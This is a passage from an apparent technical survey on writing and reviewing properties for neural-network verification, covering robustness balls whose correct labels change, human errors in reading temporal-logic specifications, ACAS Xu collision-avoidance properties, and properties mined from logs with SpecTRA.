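| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The higher figure in each row is more informative, because a robustness property covers the whole ball, so a single image in the ball with a different right answer makes the property false. Even 88% may be too low, since a more patient editor might have succeeded on some of the remaining images.

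At ε = 0.3, balls around MNIST training images of different digits do not overlap, so these properties would pass the contradiction test, although about a quarter of them require a wrong answer somewhere in the ball. How far apart a dataset's classes are depends on which images it contains, and few of MNIST's centred, tidy digits are halfway between two numbers.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had certified at ε = 0.4, meaning they had proved that, for at least 87% of test images, the network gives the dataset's label everywhere in the ball. On the 100 images altered by the algorithm, the network matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but if the hand-altered images are typical, the property it establishes requires the wrong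 output somewhere in the ball for at least three quarters of the test images.

Other networks trained for robustness also did worse than an ordinary one. Among the algorithm's images at ε = 0.4 that people relabelled, an ordinary network gave the new label to 51%. A network trained on worst-case alterations up to 0.3 did so for 16%, and another robust design for 8%. These percentages are based on only about 37 images, but the ordinary network also did better at ε = 0.3.

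Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern with a network of their own. Robust training at ε = 0.3 reduced its agreement with people on hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Altered images are easy to generate automatically but hard to label automatically. When they added 500 algorithm-made images to the training data, an ordinary network's accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% with the algorithm's labels, but only to 95.0% with labels chosen by ten people.

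### Later measurements on photographs

MNIST networks can tolerate unusually large alterations, so the 2020 results did not show whether the values of ε used for photographs were also too large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (0.031) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a network that was then the most robust on this benchmark and attacked it on all 10,000 test images. On 2,629 of them, the network was already wrong or the attack changed its answer.

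Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model, then classified the altered images. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the human raters gave the same "wrong" answer as the network.

In those 280 cases, a verifier would report a counterexample and count it against the network, even though people agree with the network's answer. This is the opposite of the MNIST result, where networks passed by giving answers that people rejected. The 280 cases also occurred at an ε less than a third of the ε at which CIFAR-10 balls would touch.

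The count is rough. The human raters were all researchers on the project, and on average they misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions too, so some of the 727 images were probably unclear before they were altered. The attack could also have missed many altered images that people would classify differently from the originals, because it searched only for images that fool one network.

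A search that finds no change of class is weak evidence that a region is safe to verify, because the result depends heavily on how one searches. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered larger photographs of animals and asked people to choose among nine categories. They limited the alterations to a straight-line distance of 30 over 150,528 colour values, a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per value. People's answers hardly changed when an ordinary network guided the alterations, but about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category when the guiding network had been trained for robustness.

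Robust networks are good at finding such images, but there is evidence that they can't replace human raters in labelling them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time on images made to set it against another. This is weak evidence of how well they match human judgement, because a person who chose one classifier's answer had to reject the other's, so the average had to be about 50%. A better test is how often people agreed with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. Those classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one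 another 81.3% of the time.

### Sentences of the wrong class

Regions for text have the same problem in a different form, because nobody can look at a point in an embedding and read the sentence. In the chatbot study, Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error of a set of regions as

(number of regions containing at least one sentence of another class) ÷ (number of regions).

To measure how often verified regions contain sentences of the wrong class, one study altered sentences that were not questions about being a robot and checked whether any fell in a verified region for robot questions. In the worst case, 3 of 3,400 regions (0.09%) contained one. One such sentence was "You a chump", an alteration of "Are you a chump?". For medical queries, none of the 989 regions contained a sentence of the other class.

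These figures probably understate the problem. Networks tested on the same regions had different numbers of intruding sentences, so the count seems to include only regions that the verifier had proved. In the worst case, the verifier had proved about 22% of the 3,400, which would make the error rate 3 in 744, or 0.4%.

More importantly, the measure counts only alterations of sentences from the other class. Altering a robot question can also turn it into something else, and the region includes the altered sentence by construction. Two annotators checked 50 rephrasings from the robot dataset that a language model had written. One judged that 20% no longer deserved their label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. Each region was built from three or four such rephrasings on average. If a fifth of rephrasings change class, independently of each other, about half of the regions contain at least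 one that has changed. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed.

The seriousness of such an error depends on the region's purpose. If every sentence in the region makes the chatbot disclose that it is a machine, a sentence that doesn't belong there causes an unnecessary disclosure. The error is more serious when the region is supposed to contain only harmless requests, because the system then provably classifies a dangerous request as safe.

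### Wrong labels at the centre

If the example at the centre of a ball has the wrong label, and the property requires that label, then the property is wrong at the centre and usually throughout the ball. Shrinking ε does not help. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images have wrong labels. A perfect network can satisfy at most 9,900 of the robustness properties. A network that satisfies 9,950 scores higher than the perfect network, but it must give the wrong answer on at least 50 of the mislabelled images.

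Many of these errors take little computation to find. Running the network once on the input at the centre shows whether the network's output differs from the label, so no verifier is needed. If they differ, a person can decide which is right. Geng and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a test image labelled 7 that meets a precondition they had verified for the digit 1.

Comparing the network's output with the label misses the error when the network has learned the wrong label, because the two then agree. Sorting pairs of differently labelled inputs by distance can still expose it. In SVHN, the closest such pair, excluding duplicates, was an image labelled 5 and one labelled 1, and Yang and colleagues judged the label 1 clearly wrong. Other labels are debatable. Casadio and colleagues found "are robot you you a" labelled as not a robot question, apparently because it is ungrammatical,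 although a scrambled robot question could look much the same.

### What a small ε avoids and what it costs

A small enough ε avoids most changes of class inside a ball. At ε = 1/255, people can't see the alteration, so the right answer can change only if the original was already borderline. But the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 shows that an ε that sounds small may still be too large.

The drawback is low support on new images, though not on slightly altered known ones. Another measurement by Yang and colleagues indicates how large the balls would have to be to contain new images. They gave the images random labels and measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. With nine or ten classes, roughly nine tenths of the training images have a different label, so this is close to the distance to the nearest training image with any label. The measured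 distance averaged 0.90 on MNIST, 0.48 on CIFAR-10, 0.27 on SVHN and 0.48 on Restricted ImageNet.

These distances are two to six times the ε at which differently labelled balls first touch. On MNIST, a ball would need an ε of about 0.90 to reach a typical test image, but at an ε of 0.4 a person with an image editor could already change the digit in 88% of cases. So no single ε is large enough for the balls to contain typical new images and small enough that the property still requires the right label.

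Choosing a separate ε for each example would not help much. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of another class is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.475 in the random-label experiment. The nearest image of another class is thus hardly further away than the nearest image overall, so a ball large enough to include the nearest image will often include one of another class too.

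Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as the original task. If a measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest example, without a neural network.

Regions of other shapes can cover more, but they need the same checks. For preconditions that specify which neurons are on or off, Geng and colleagues propose using a verifier to confirm that no input can meet the preconditions for two different classes.

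## What human review can and cannot catch

People have to judge whether a car should brake at 100 m, or whether a smudged digit is still a 3, because a solver cannot determine this. When they review a property, they need to check both that the requirement is the one they want and that the formula expresses it.

Answering the first question takes knowledge of the domain, while the second takes skill in reading formulas. A driving instructor can object to "brake whenever the vehicle ahead is within 100 m and the closing speed is at least 5 m/s" without knowing logic. A verification engineer who knows nothing about brakes can notice that a file divides the distance by 30 instead of 100. If a team asks one person to approve the property as a whole, it may get an answer to only one of the questions.

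Nearly all the experiments concern the second question, because researchers can work out the right answer in advance and count how often people find it.

### Experiments on reading formulas

Temporal logics are languages for stating requirements about time, and researchers often describe them as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim and found 25. Three cited social science research in support. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

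Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. They also saw a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), which limits quantities over time, for instance "at every step from 0 to 10, stay left of column 5". They had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that satisfied the specification, whether blue would lose with at least one such plan, or whether no plan satisfied it.

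Each person judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications guaranteed that blue would win, so someone who approved them all without reading them would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to err by approving bad specifications. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants were satisfied once they had found a single winning plan. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the reviewer misses the failures it allows.

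Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right. It was higher for correct answers, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity was only weakly correlated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). Participants preferred indented English text to raw formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to how well they judged the specification.

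*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. In a simpler game, a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw paths before answering. A "valid" answer required three paths that satisfied the specification and won, and an "invalid" answer required one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

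| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew no paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who gave up. The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, but the groups were small, with 15 people in the best group and 13 in the group that drew no paths. The 95% interval for the five-point difference between those two groups runs from about −6 to +16 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Even the best group got a third of its answers wrong, while guessing would get half wrong.

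The rule for answering "valid" may have been part of the problem. One losing path proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning paths don't prove that it is valid, because another path could still lose. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but didn't notice that the robot could still lose. One participant's better strategy was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

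*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) separately tested how well people read and write formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The project began after a speaker made a mistake while introducing this logic at a research talk and nobody in the audience, which included some experts, noticed. The table gives the share of wrong answers for reading and for writing.

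| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a formula for "whenever red is on, blue is on" constrains only the first moment. Some students wrote "red is always on until red is off". If red is on at the first moment, this requires it both to stay on forever and to go off, so the formula holds only when red is off at the first moment. Checking whether any sequence satisfies the formula would catch neither mistake, because some sequences satisfy each one. In 19 answers, the formula matched a different but reasonable reading of the English. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point or that it changes from off to on. Greater skill in logic would not have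 fixed these answers, because the fault was in the English requirement.

Older studies of Z, a language for specifying software, had similar results, according to a summary by Siu and colleagues. Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists often reasoned about Z specifications with the shortcuts of everyday language, particularly when the specifications referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a course on specification, who were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. The figure for implications is the most relevant to neural networks, because their properties can take the form "P implies Q".

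### From temporal formulas to boxes of inputs

No experiment seems to have measured how well people review the input–output properties given to neural network verifiers. Most of these properties describe a single moment, so a writer cannot leave out an "always" or misuse an "until". In the data from Greenman and colleagues, people wrote 398 formulas and got about 44% of them wrong. At most 19 of the 398 (5%) contained a mistake that could also occur in a formula that doesn't involve time, such as writing "x and y" for "if x then y", using the wrong variable or leaving out parentheses. By this measure, simple box-shaped properties should be much easier to get right.

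The approval bias is more likely to carry over. A reviewer of a network property has to consider whether the required output is right for every input in the region, just as the players had to consider every plan. Someone who checks "brake whenever d ≤ 100 and v ≥ 5" by picturing a car 20 m away at 15 m/s will approve it. The problem appears only at the far corner of the region, where the other vehicle is 100 m away and the closing speed is 5 m/s. Siu and colleagues report signs of the same bias in the studies of Z and in their reanalysis of data from Greenman and colleagues, so it is probably not limited to grid games.

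The results apply most directly to sets of properties for a controller. The question "If the network obeys all these rules, will the aircraft always avoid a collision?" has the same form as the one in the game, but the physics is harder. Professional reviewers would know more than most of the participants and have more at stake, but the experts' misplaced confidence is a reason not to assume that reviewers would do better.

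### How experts have written properties

The only evidence on the first question, whether a requirement is the right one, comes from records of what experts wrote and what happened afterwards. This may be the more important question. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who observed that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them.

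The best-documented set of properties is for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software formulated them. Katz and colleagues list ten, which are meant to ensure that the networks give consistent advice within a region and do not advise unnecessary turns, or strong turns when the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for some time. None of the ten covers the purpose of the whole system, which is to avoid collisions, and Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

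Properties of this kind usually forbid a bad action and allow all others. In an example from Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, an intruder is dangerously close, and the property forbids "clear of conflict" but allows all four turns. Experts can agree on such a property more easily because they don't have to decide which turn is best, but a network that turns towards the intruder still satisfies the property.

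A reviewer who checks only the English description of a property may approve far more than the verifier proves, because the description can be much broader than the formula. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives both for a property that applies when "the intruder is distant and is significantly slower than the ownship" (the aircraft that carries the system). The formula requires the intruder to be at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) says the system operates at distances of up to 60,760 feet, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. The property therefore covers only the top 8% of distances, the top 5% of ownship speeds and the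 bottom 5% of intruder speeds. An intruder 50,000 feet away at 200 feet per second is also distant and slow compared with an ownship at 1,000, but the property doesn't cover it.

Reading the numbers alone is no easier. *SpecRepair* (2021) gives the precondition for an intruder straight ahead as

[1500, 1800] × [−0.06, 0.06] × [3.10, ∞] × [980, ∞] × [960, ∞].

To review this, a reader has to know the order and units of the inputs, and that a relative heading of 3.10 radians means the other aircraft is flying almost directly at the ownship. A reader who knows this can find a serious limitation with a little arithmetic. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they come within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. That distance counts as a near mid-air collision if they are at the same altitude. In that time, the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second,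 moves the ownship only about 12 feet sideways.

At equal altitude, the required turn comes too late to help. In most head-on approaches, the property would not apply to any advisory. The networks give one advisory per second, and the distance shrinks by at least 1,940 feet between advisories, so at most about 15% of approaches have an advisory within the property's 300-foot band. The proof is a useful check against absurd advice, but it does not show that the networks avoid this kind of collision.

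When a property fails, experts have to decide whether the network or the property is at fault. On ACAS Xu they reached both conclusions. They accepted the 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score. Another property required a network used after a "weak left" advisory, when the vertical separation is large, either to continue with "weak left" or to switch to "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was designed to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address it.

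The lookup table gave the team an independent standard for that decision. Without one, a team may be tempted to excuse an awkward failure after seeing it. That is harder to do if the team has already agreed on which exceptions are acceptable.

Aviation regulators have also looked at how verification could help with approving neural networks. *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, on using formal methods in the design of systems that learn from data. The project's example is a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life, which is how long the component can stay in service. Ladner and colleagues report that a related Collins benchmark in the verification competition includes robustness and monotonicity properties.

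A monotonicity property for such a network might require that stronger vibration never increase the predicted life. An engineer might point out that a healthy part also vibrates more under a heavier load, so the property can require the wrong output when the two inputs being compared differ in load. The property is much easier to defend if the inputs may differ only in vibration. A reviewer needs to know how machines wear out, as well as logic, to choose between these versions.

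Other requirements need hardly any expert opinion. NN4Sys, the benchmark of networks that run parts of computer systems, includes networks that estimate how many database rows a query will match. Ladner and colleagues explain that a larger input should give a larger output. As long as "larger" allows for equality, this follows from what a query is, because a broader query can't match fewer rows. By comparison, "Do not choose the worst video quality when conditions are good" is a matter of judgement, and Lin and colleagues, who wrote the templates, call their properties subjective. Reviewers could check a property more thoroughly if its author recorded the reason for it, such as a definition, a physical law, a trusted table or an opinion.

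### Missing properties

Reviewing a list of properties one at a time cannot reveal that one is missing. The example braking network shows how serious an omission can be. It satisfies the braking property, and it satisfies the property that requires coasting when d ≥ 80 and v ≤ 5. Neither looks unreasonable. The network brakes when v/30 − d/100 exceeds 0.2, which is the same as

v > 6 + 0.3d.

Suppose that braking lowers the closing speed by 8 m/s every second and that coasting leaves it unchanged. A car that approaches at 15 m/s starts braking 30 m away. Once its speed falls to the limit, it coasts until the limit drops below its speed, then brakes again. Its speed therefore follows the limit down to 6 m/s at d = 0, and it hits the vehicle ahead at about that speed. A car that approaches at less than 6 m/s never brakes. The car crashes every time, even though both proofs are correct.

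Bak and Tran looked for failures of this kind in the ACAS Xu networks by analysing the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and so changes the next input. They made the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only finitely many inputs, and divided all collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, a program computed the states that could have led there one second earlier, ran the networks on them, and kept those in which the networks would have given the advisory needed to get there. It repeated this step until no earlier states remained or it reached a state in which the intruder was still out of range. In the second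 case, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks also allowed a collision. In one, a faster intruder comes from behind, and the networks turn the ownship back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. A property that only requires the ownship to turn would not rule this out.

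In another encounter, lasting 159 seconds, the advice changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the input for its direction jumps from −π to π, although the direction has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. It suggests a missing property that an expert could have written in one sentence: two inputs that describe the same situation must produce the same advice. A verifier could check this by running two copies of the network, one with −π and one with π.

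Such collisions are rare. In Bak and Tran's random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude contained 17 collisions on average, and 1.5 million with changing vertical separation contained 0.07. The networks are also an early prototype, so the result does not describe a system in service. Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system avoids all collisions for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000, they found a collision with the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

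People still have to approve the property used in closed-loop analysis, but "never come within 500 feet at the same altitude" is easier to judge than ten separate boxes. The harder task becomes judging the assumptions about how the aircraft and the intruder fly.

### Physical units and structured sentences

Vehicle, the specification language that works in physical units, lets reviewers read a property in a more readable form than the verifier's input. It then compiles the property into the queries that the verifier needs. For the braking property, the reviewer would see limits of 20 m and 15 m/s, and a separate definition that divides distance by 100 and speed by 30. One property can turn into many queries, in ways that the manual describes as non-obvious. Vehicle combines the verifier's answers into one result for the original property.

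Vehicle prevents some errors instead of relying on people to notice them. Nobody has to negate the property by hand, and the scaling appears once instead of in every bound. The scaling definition can still be wrong, but a reviewer has only one place to check. Vehicle also stores fingerprints of the networks and datasets used in a proof, so a team can check whether these files have changed since the proof.

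FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, gives the writer a sentence with fixed slots for the condition, component, timing and response, such as "when d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 15, the controller shall immediately brake". FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and inserts the "always", which should prevent the most common writing error that Greenman and colleagues found. A property about a single moment has little timing to get wrong, so FRET is more useful for requirements on the whole system, such as how soon the car must stop.

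Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on whether reviewers catch more wrong properties with Vehicle or FRET than without them. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people liked the English format but did no better with it, which is a reason for caution. Both tools probably help more by preventing encoding errors than by improving people's judgement of what a property implies.

### Examples on both sides of a limit

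Concrete cases let a domain expert judge a property without reading logic. The most useful cases are close to the property's limits. At d = 20 and v = 15, when contact is 1.33 seconds away, the braking property requires the car to brake. At d = 21 and v = 30, it doesn't require braking, although contact is only 0.7 seconds away. An expert who sees both cases is likely to ask why the property doesn't cover the more urgent one.

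Cases should also come from the part of the region where the requirement is most doubtful, because people tend not to look there unprompted. For a property that requires braking, that is the point with the longest time to contact. When there are many inputs, a program has to choose the cases. A reviewer could go through all 32 corners of a box with five inputs, but a box with 30 inputs has over a billion.

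Hurley and colleagues suggest generating such edge cases automatically, but they did not test this. Their participants had to invent their own examples, which is harder. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) provides some evidence for a related method. A program tries to work out which temporal formula a teacher has in mind, while the teacher only labels example sequences and answers questions in plain language. The program identified every target formula in the benchmarks with few questions.

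A reviewer can help choose between candidate properties by judging a case where they disagree. Suppose one candidate requires a car to brake when an obstacle is at most 20 m away and the speed is at least 15 m/s, and another requires it whenever contact is less than 1.5 seconds away. At 30 m and 25 m/s, contact is 1.2 seconds away, so only the second requires braking. A driving instructor can say what the car should do there, and the answer counts against one of the candidates. If every answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough to pick one out of 1,024. This works only if the right property is among the candidates, and a single mistaken answer can eliminate it.

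Siu and colleagues propose a simpler change, which is also untested. They would show reviewers several specifications and ask which one is valid, so that reviewers can't just approve whatever is in front of them.

Because reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, a team could test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose someone secretly alters ten properties in a long list, and the reviewers find six of them along with three genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the list originally contained about five genuine errors, of which about two remain undetected. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it will be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than the genuine ones.

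Experts can also recognise a good property that none of them had thought to write. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracted candidate properties from an ACAS Xu network, and domain experts confirmed that one was valid and new. Because reviewers tend to approve what they are shown, a confirmation like this is stronger evidence if the experts also reject false candidates mixed in with the real ones.

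## Mining properties from data and trusted algorithms

A reviewer can judge only properties that have been proposed, but a program can propose them. Software engineers call this specification mining. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) lists older tools for it, including Daikon, which infers conditions on a program's data that probably always hold, and Texada, which looks for temporal formulas that fit a template. The same approach can produce properties for neural networks, but these mined properties remain candidates until someone has checked them.

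### Sources, forms and scores

A property miner needs a source of correct behaviour other than the network being verified. If it learned only from the network's outputs, the properties it produced would include the network's mistakes, and the network would satisfy them. The source can be labelled data, measurements of a physical system, or an older program that people trust.

The miner also needs a form for its properties. A common choice is a box of inputs plus a list of allowed outputs, because verifiers handle boxes well and people can read them.

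To choose between candidates, the miner needs a score. Most scores combine support with confidence. For a set of properties Ψ and a log D of inputs with trusted outputs,

confidence(Ψ, D) = (covered inputs whose trusted outputs satisfy every property that applies) ÷ (covered inputs),

where an input is covered if it meets at least one precondition. Suppose a trusted controller drove the test car and braked in 114 of the 120 recorded steps that the braking property covers. The property then has a confidence of 95%.

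Support and confidence are not enough to judge mined properties. The property "at any distance and speed, brake or coast" has 100% support and 100% confidence because it excludes nothing. A set of 10,000 properties that each cover a single recorded step also scores 100% on both, but it would cover almost none of the next drive. A useful score therefore has to use held-out data and penalise properties that allow too many outputs.

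### How SpecTRA builds its properties

Chaudhary and colleagues found that the 2023 competition properties had no support in their logs, and they mine replacements from the same logs with a program called SpecTRA. SpecTRA needs no access to the trusted algorithms' code. The video streaming logs come from a buffer-based algorithm, which chooses the video quality based on how much video is in the buffer, and from model predictive control, which plans several pieces ahead. The congestion control logs come from BBR and Cubic, which run inside operating systems.

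SpecTRA first divides the range of each input into equal parts. The video properties use four inputs: the buffer level and the last three download times. Dividing each into 100 parts makes 100 million cells, nearly all of them empty.

SpecTRA then keeps a cell only if both algorithms' logs contain enough steps there and at least one possible output appears in neither log. Otherwise, there would be too little data or no output for a property to rule out. An output counts as acceptable if either algorithm chose it, which stops the properties from copying the quirks of one algorithm.

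SpecTRA then groups the remaining cells. The video player can choose among six bitrates, so there are 62 combinations of one to five allowed bitrates. For each combination, SpecTRA collects the cells whose logged outputs all belong to it. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN finds dense groups among these cells and ignores isolated ones. The smallest box around each group becomes a precondition, and the outputs logged in that group's cells become its postcondition.

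A box can contain cells that were not in the group. Suppose two trusted controllers both brake when contact is less than 1.5 seconds away and coast otherwise, and the cells measure 10 m by 5 m/s. Both controllers always brake in these three cells:

- 0 to 10 m at 10 to 15 m/s
- 0 to 10 m at 15 to 20 m/s
- 10 to 20 m at 15 to 20 m/s

The smallest box around them covers 0 to 20 m and 10 to 20 m/s, so it also includes the cell from 10 to 20 m and 10 to 15 m/s. At 20 m and 10 m/s, contact is two seconds away and both controllers coast, but the mined property requires braking.

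SpecTRA tries to limit this error by keeping the boxes small. Its goal is to

minimise Vol(Ψ) subject to Cov(Ψ) ≥ τ_cov, and Rep(S) ≥ τ_rep and Out(S) ≤ τ_max for every property S in Ψ.

Vol(Ψ) is the sum of the boxes' volumes. Cov(Ψ) is the share of the kept cells that lie in at least one box, Rep(S) is the share that lie in the box of S, and Out(S) is the number of outputs that S allows. The coverage condition rules out having no properties, which would otherwise be the best solution. The representation condition prevents every cell from having its own property, and the cap on outputs prevents a property from allowing every output. Without the volume term, one enormous box would be an acceptable solution.

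For video streaming, the researchers set τ_cov to 1, τ_rep to 0.01 and τ_max to 5. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so the clustering approximates a solution and may not reach full coverage. It takes less than 30 seconds and produces 30 properties for video streaming and one for congestion control. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues presented the same algorithm and two applications again at a machine learning workshop in July 2025, in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Networking Systems*.

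### Reading the mined video properties

One of the 30 properties applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video, the last two downloads took 2.8 to 6.6 seconds each, and the one before them took 5.4 to 9.2 seconds. It allows only the two lowest bitrates, 300 and 750 kilobits per second (kbps). This makes sense because the player has only about one 4-second piece left, so playback will stall if the next download takes 6 seconds. The odd limits, such as 6.6, are grid lines about 1.3 seconds apart.

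Another property forbids only the lowest bitrate when the buffer holds 10.9 to 12.3 seconds, even if the last download took as long as 7.9 seconds. The hand-written properties that Eliyahu and colleagues published in 2021 forbid the lowest bitrate only when downloads take less than 4 seconds. The mined property is plausible, and it covers slower downloads that the experts' properties did not.

Other properties in the set are harder to defend. One, which has a lower limit of 1.5 seconds on the second-to-last download time instead of 2.8, allows 300, 750 and 2,850 kbps but forbids 1,200 and 1,850. No engineer would want a player to forbid the two middle bitrates but allow a much higher one. The gap comes from what the two algorithms happened to choose in the logs.

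A further property covers a much larger box and forbids 2,850 kbps throughout it. Together, these two properties allow only 300 and 750 kbps, so the sensible property discussed first adds nothing to the set. Two properties with some of the broadest boxes also conflict. One allows 4,300 kbps, which means a trusted algorithm chose that bitrate somewhere in its box, but the other forbids 4,300 kbps in a box that contains the first. At least one trusted algorithm therefore violates the rules that SpecTRA derived from it.

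*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to check whether rules extracted from a network hold, whether they are consistent and whether they determine an output for every input. Most of these problems are co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The consistency of the 30 video properties, however, is easy to check by eye, because they all allow 750 kbps.

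This also means that a player that always chooses 750 kbps satisfies the whole set, even though it would give viewers a poor picture on fast connections. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest using the properties to compare networks that also perform well. The performance score has to be part of that comparison because the properties alone don't rule out the constant player.

### Support and confidence on new logs

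The table gives results on test logs from network conditions that SpecTRA did not use. Pensieve is the neural network for video streaming, and the hand-written properties come from Eliyahu and colleagues.

| Log | Mined: support | Mined: confidence | Hand-written: support | Hand-written: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 96% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Model predictive control | 59% | 87% | 7% | 84% |
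| Pensieve, small | 13% | 99% | 25% | 85% |
| Pensieve, medium | 26% | 97% | 13% | 91% |
| Pensieve, big | 21% | 98% | 18% | 92% |
| BBR | 74% | 81% | 1% | 38% |
| Cubic | 79% | 79% | 7% | 42% |

As on the training logs, the mined properties cover far more of the trusted algorithms' behaviour than the hand-written ones, but less of the small Pensieve network's behaviour. The comparison is rough because the hand-written properties describe sequences of steps, and Chaudhary and colleagues had to adapt them to single steps.

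High confidence on the test logs shows that the algorithms behave similarly under new conditions, but not that they behave well, because the same algorithms supplied both the properties and the answers.

The confidence figures do measure how much the boxes distort the evidence. A postcondition allows every output logged in the cells from which SpecTRA built it, so no training step in those cells can break the property. Yet model predictive control broke at least one applicable property in 13% of the covered training steps. All of these violations must have occurred in cells that a box included even though they were not in its group.

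The single congestion-control property has a more basic fault, which is that networks satisfy it almost automatically. It requires the sending rate to go up or down but never stay the same, and a network that outputs a real number will rarely output exactly zero, which would leave the rate unchanged. The property covers at least 96% of the test steps of each of the three versions of the Aurora neural network, and all three have 100% confidence.

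The property cannot be proved for any network that people would want to use, because Aurora's output changes continuously with its inputs. A network that raises the rate at one point in the box and lowers it at another has to output zero somewhere between them, which the property forbids. Only a network that always raises the rate, or always lowers it, could satisfy the property throughout the box. The fault comes from reducing a continuous output to "up", "down" and "unchanged" and then forbidding the middle value. The experiment did not expose this fault because the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on all three networks.

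### What a refuted property means

Chaudhary and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN ten minutes for each video property. On the small Pensieve network, it proved 5 of the 30, refuted 20 and timed out on 5. On the big network, it proved 1, refuted 28 and timed out on 1. These results are compatible with confidence of 98% or 99%, because confidence measures behaviour on typical inputs, while a verifier searches for a single exception anywhere in the box.

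The boxes overlap so much that choosing 4,300 kbps once, with a nearly empty buffer and slow downloads, can break at least four properties, so the 20 refutations are not 20 separate faults.

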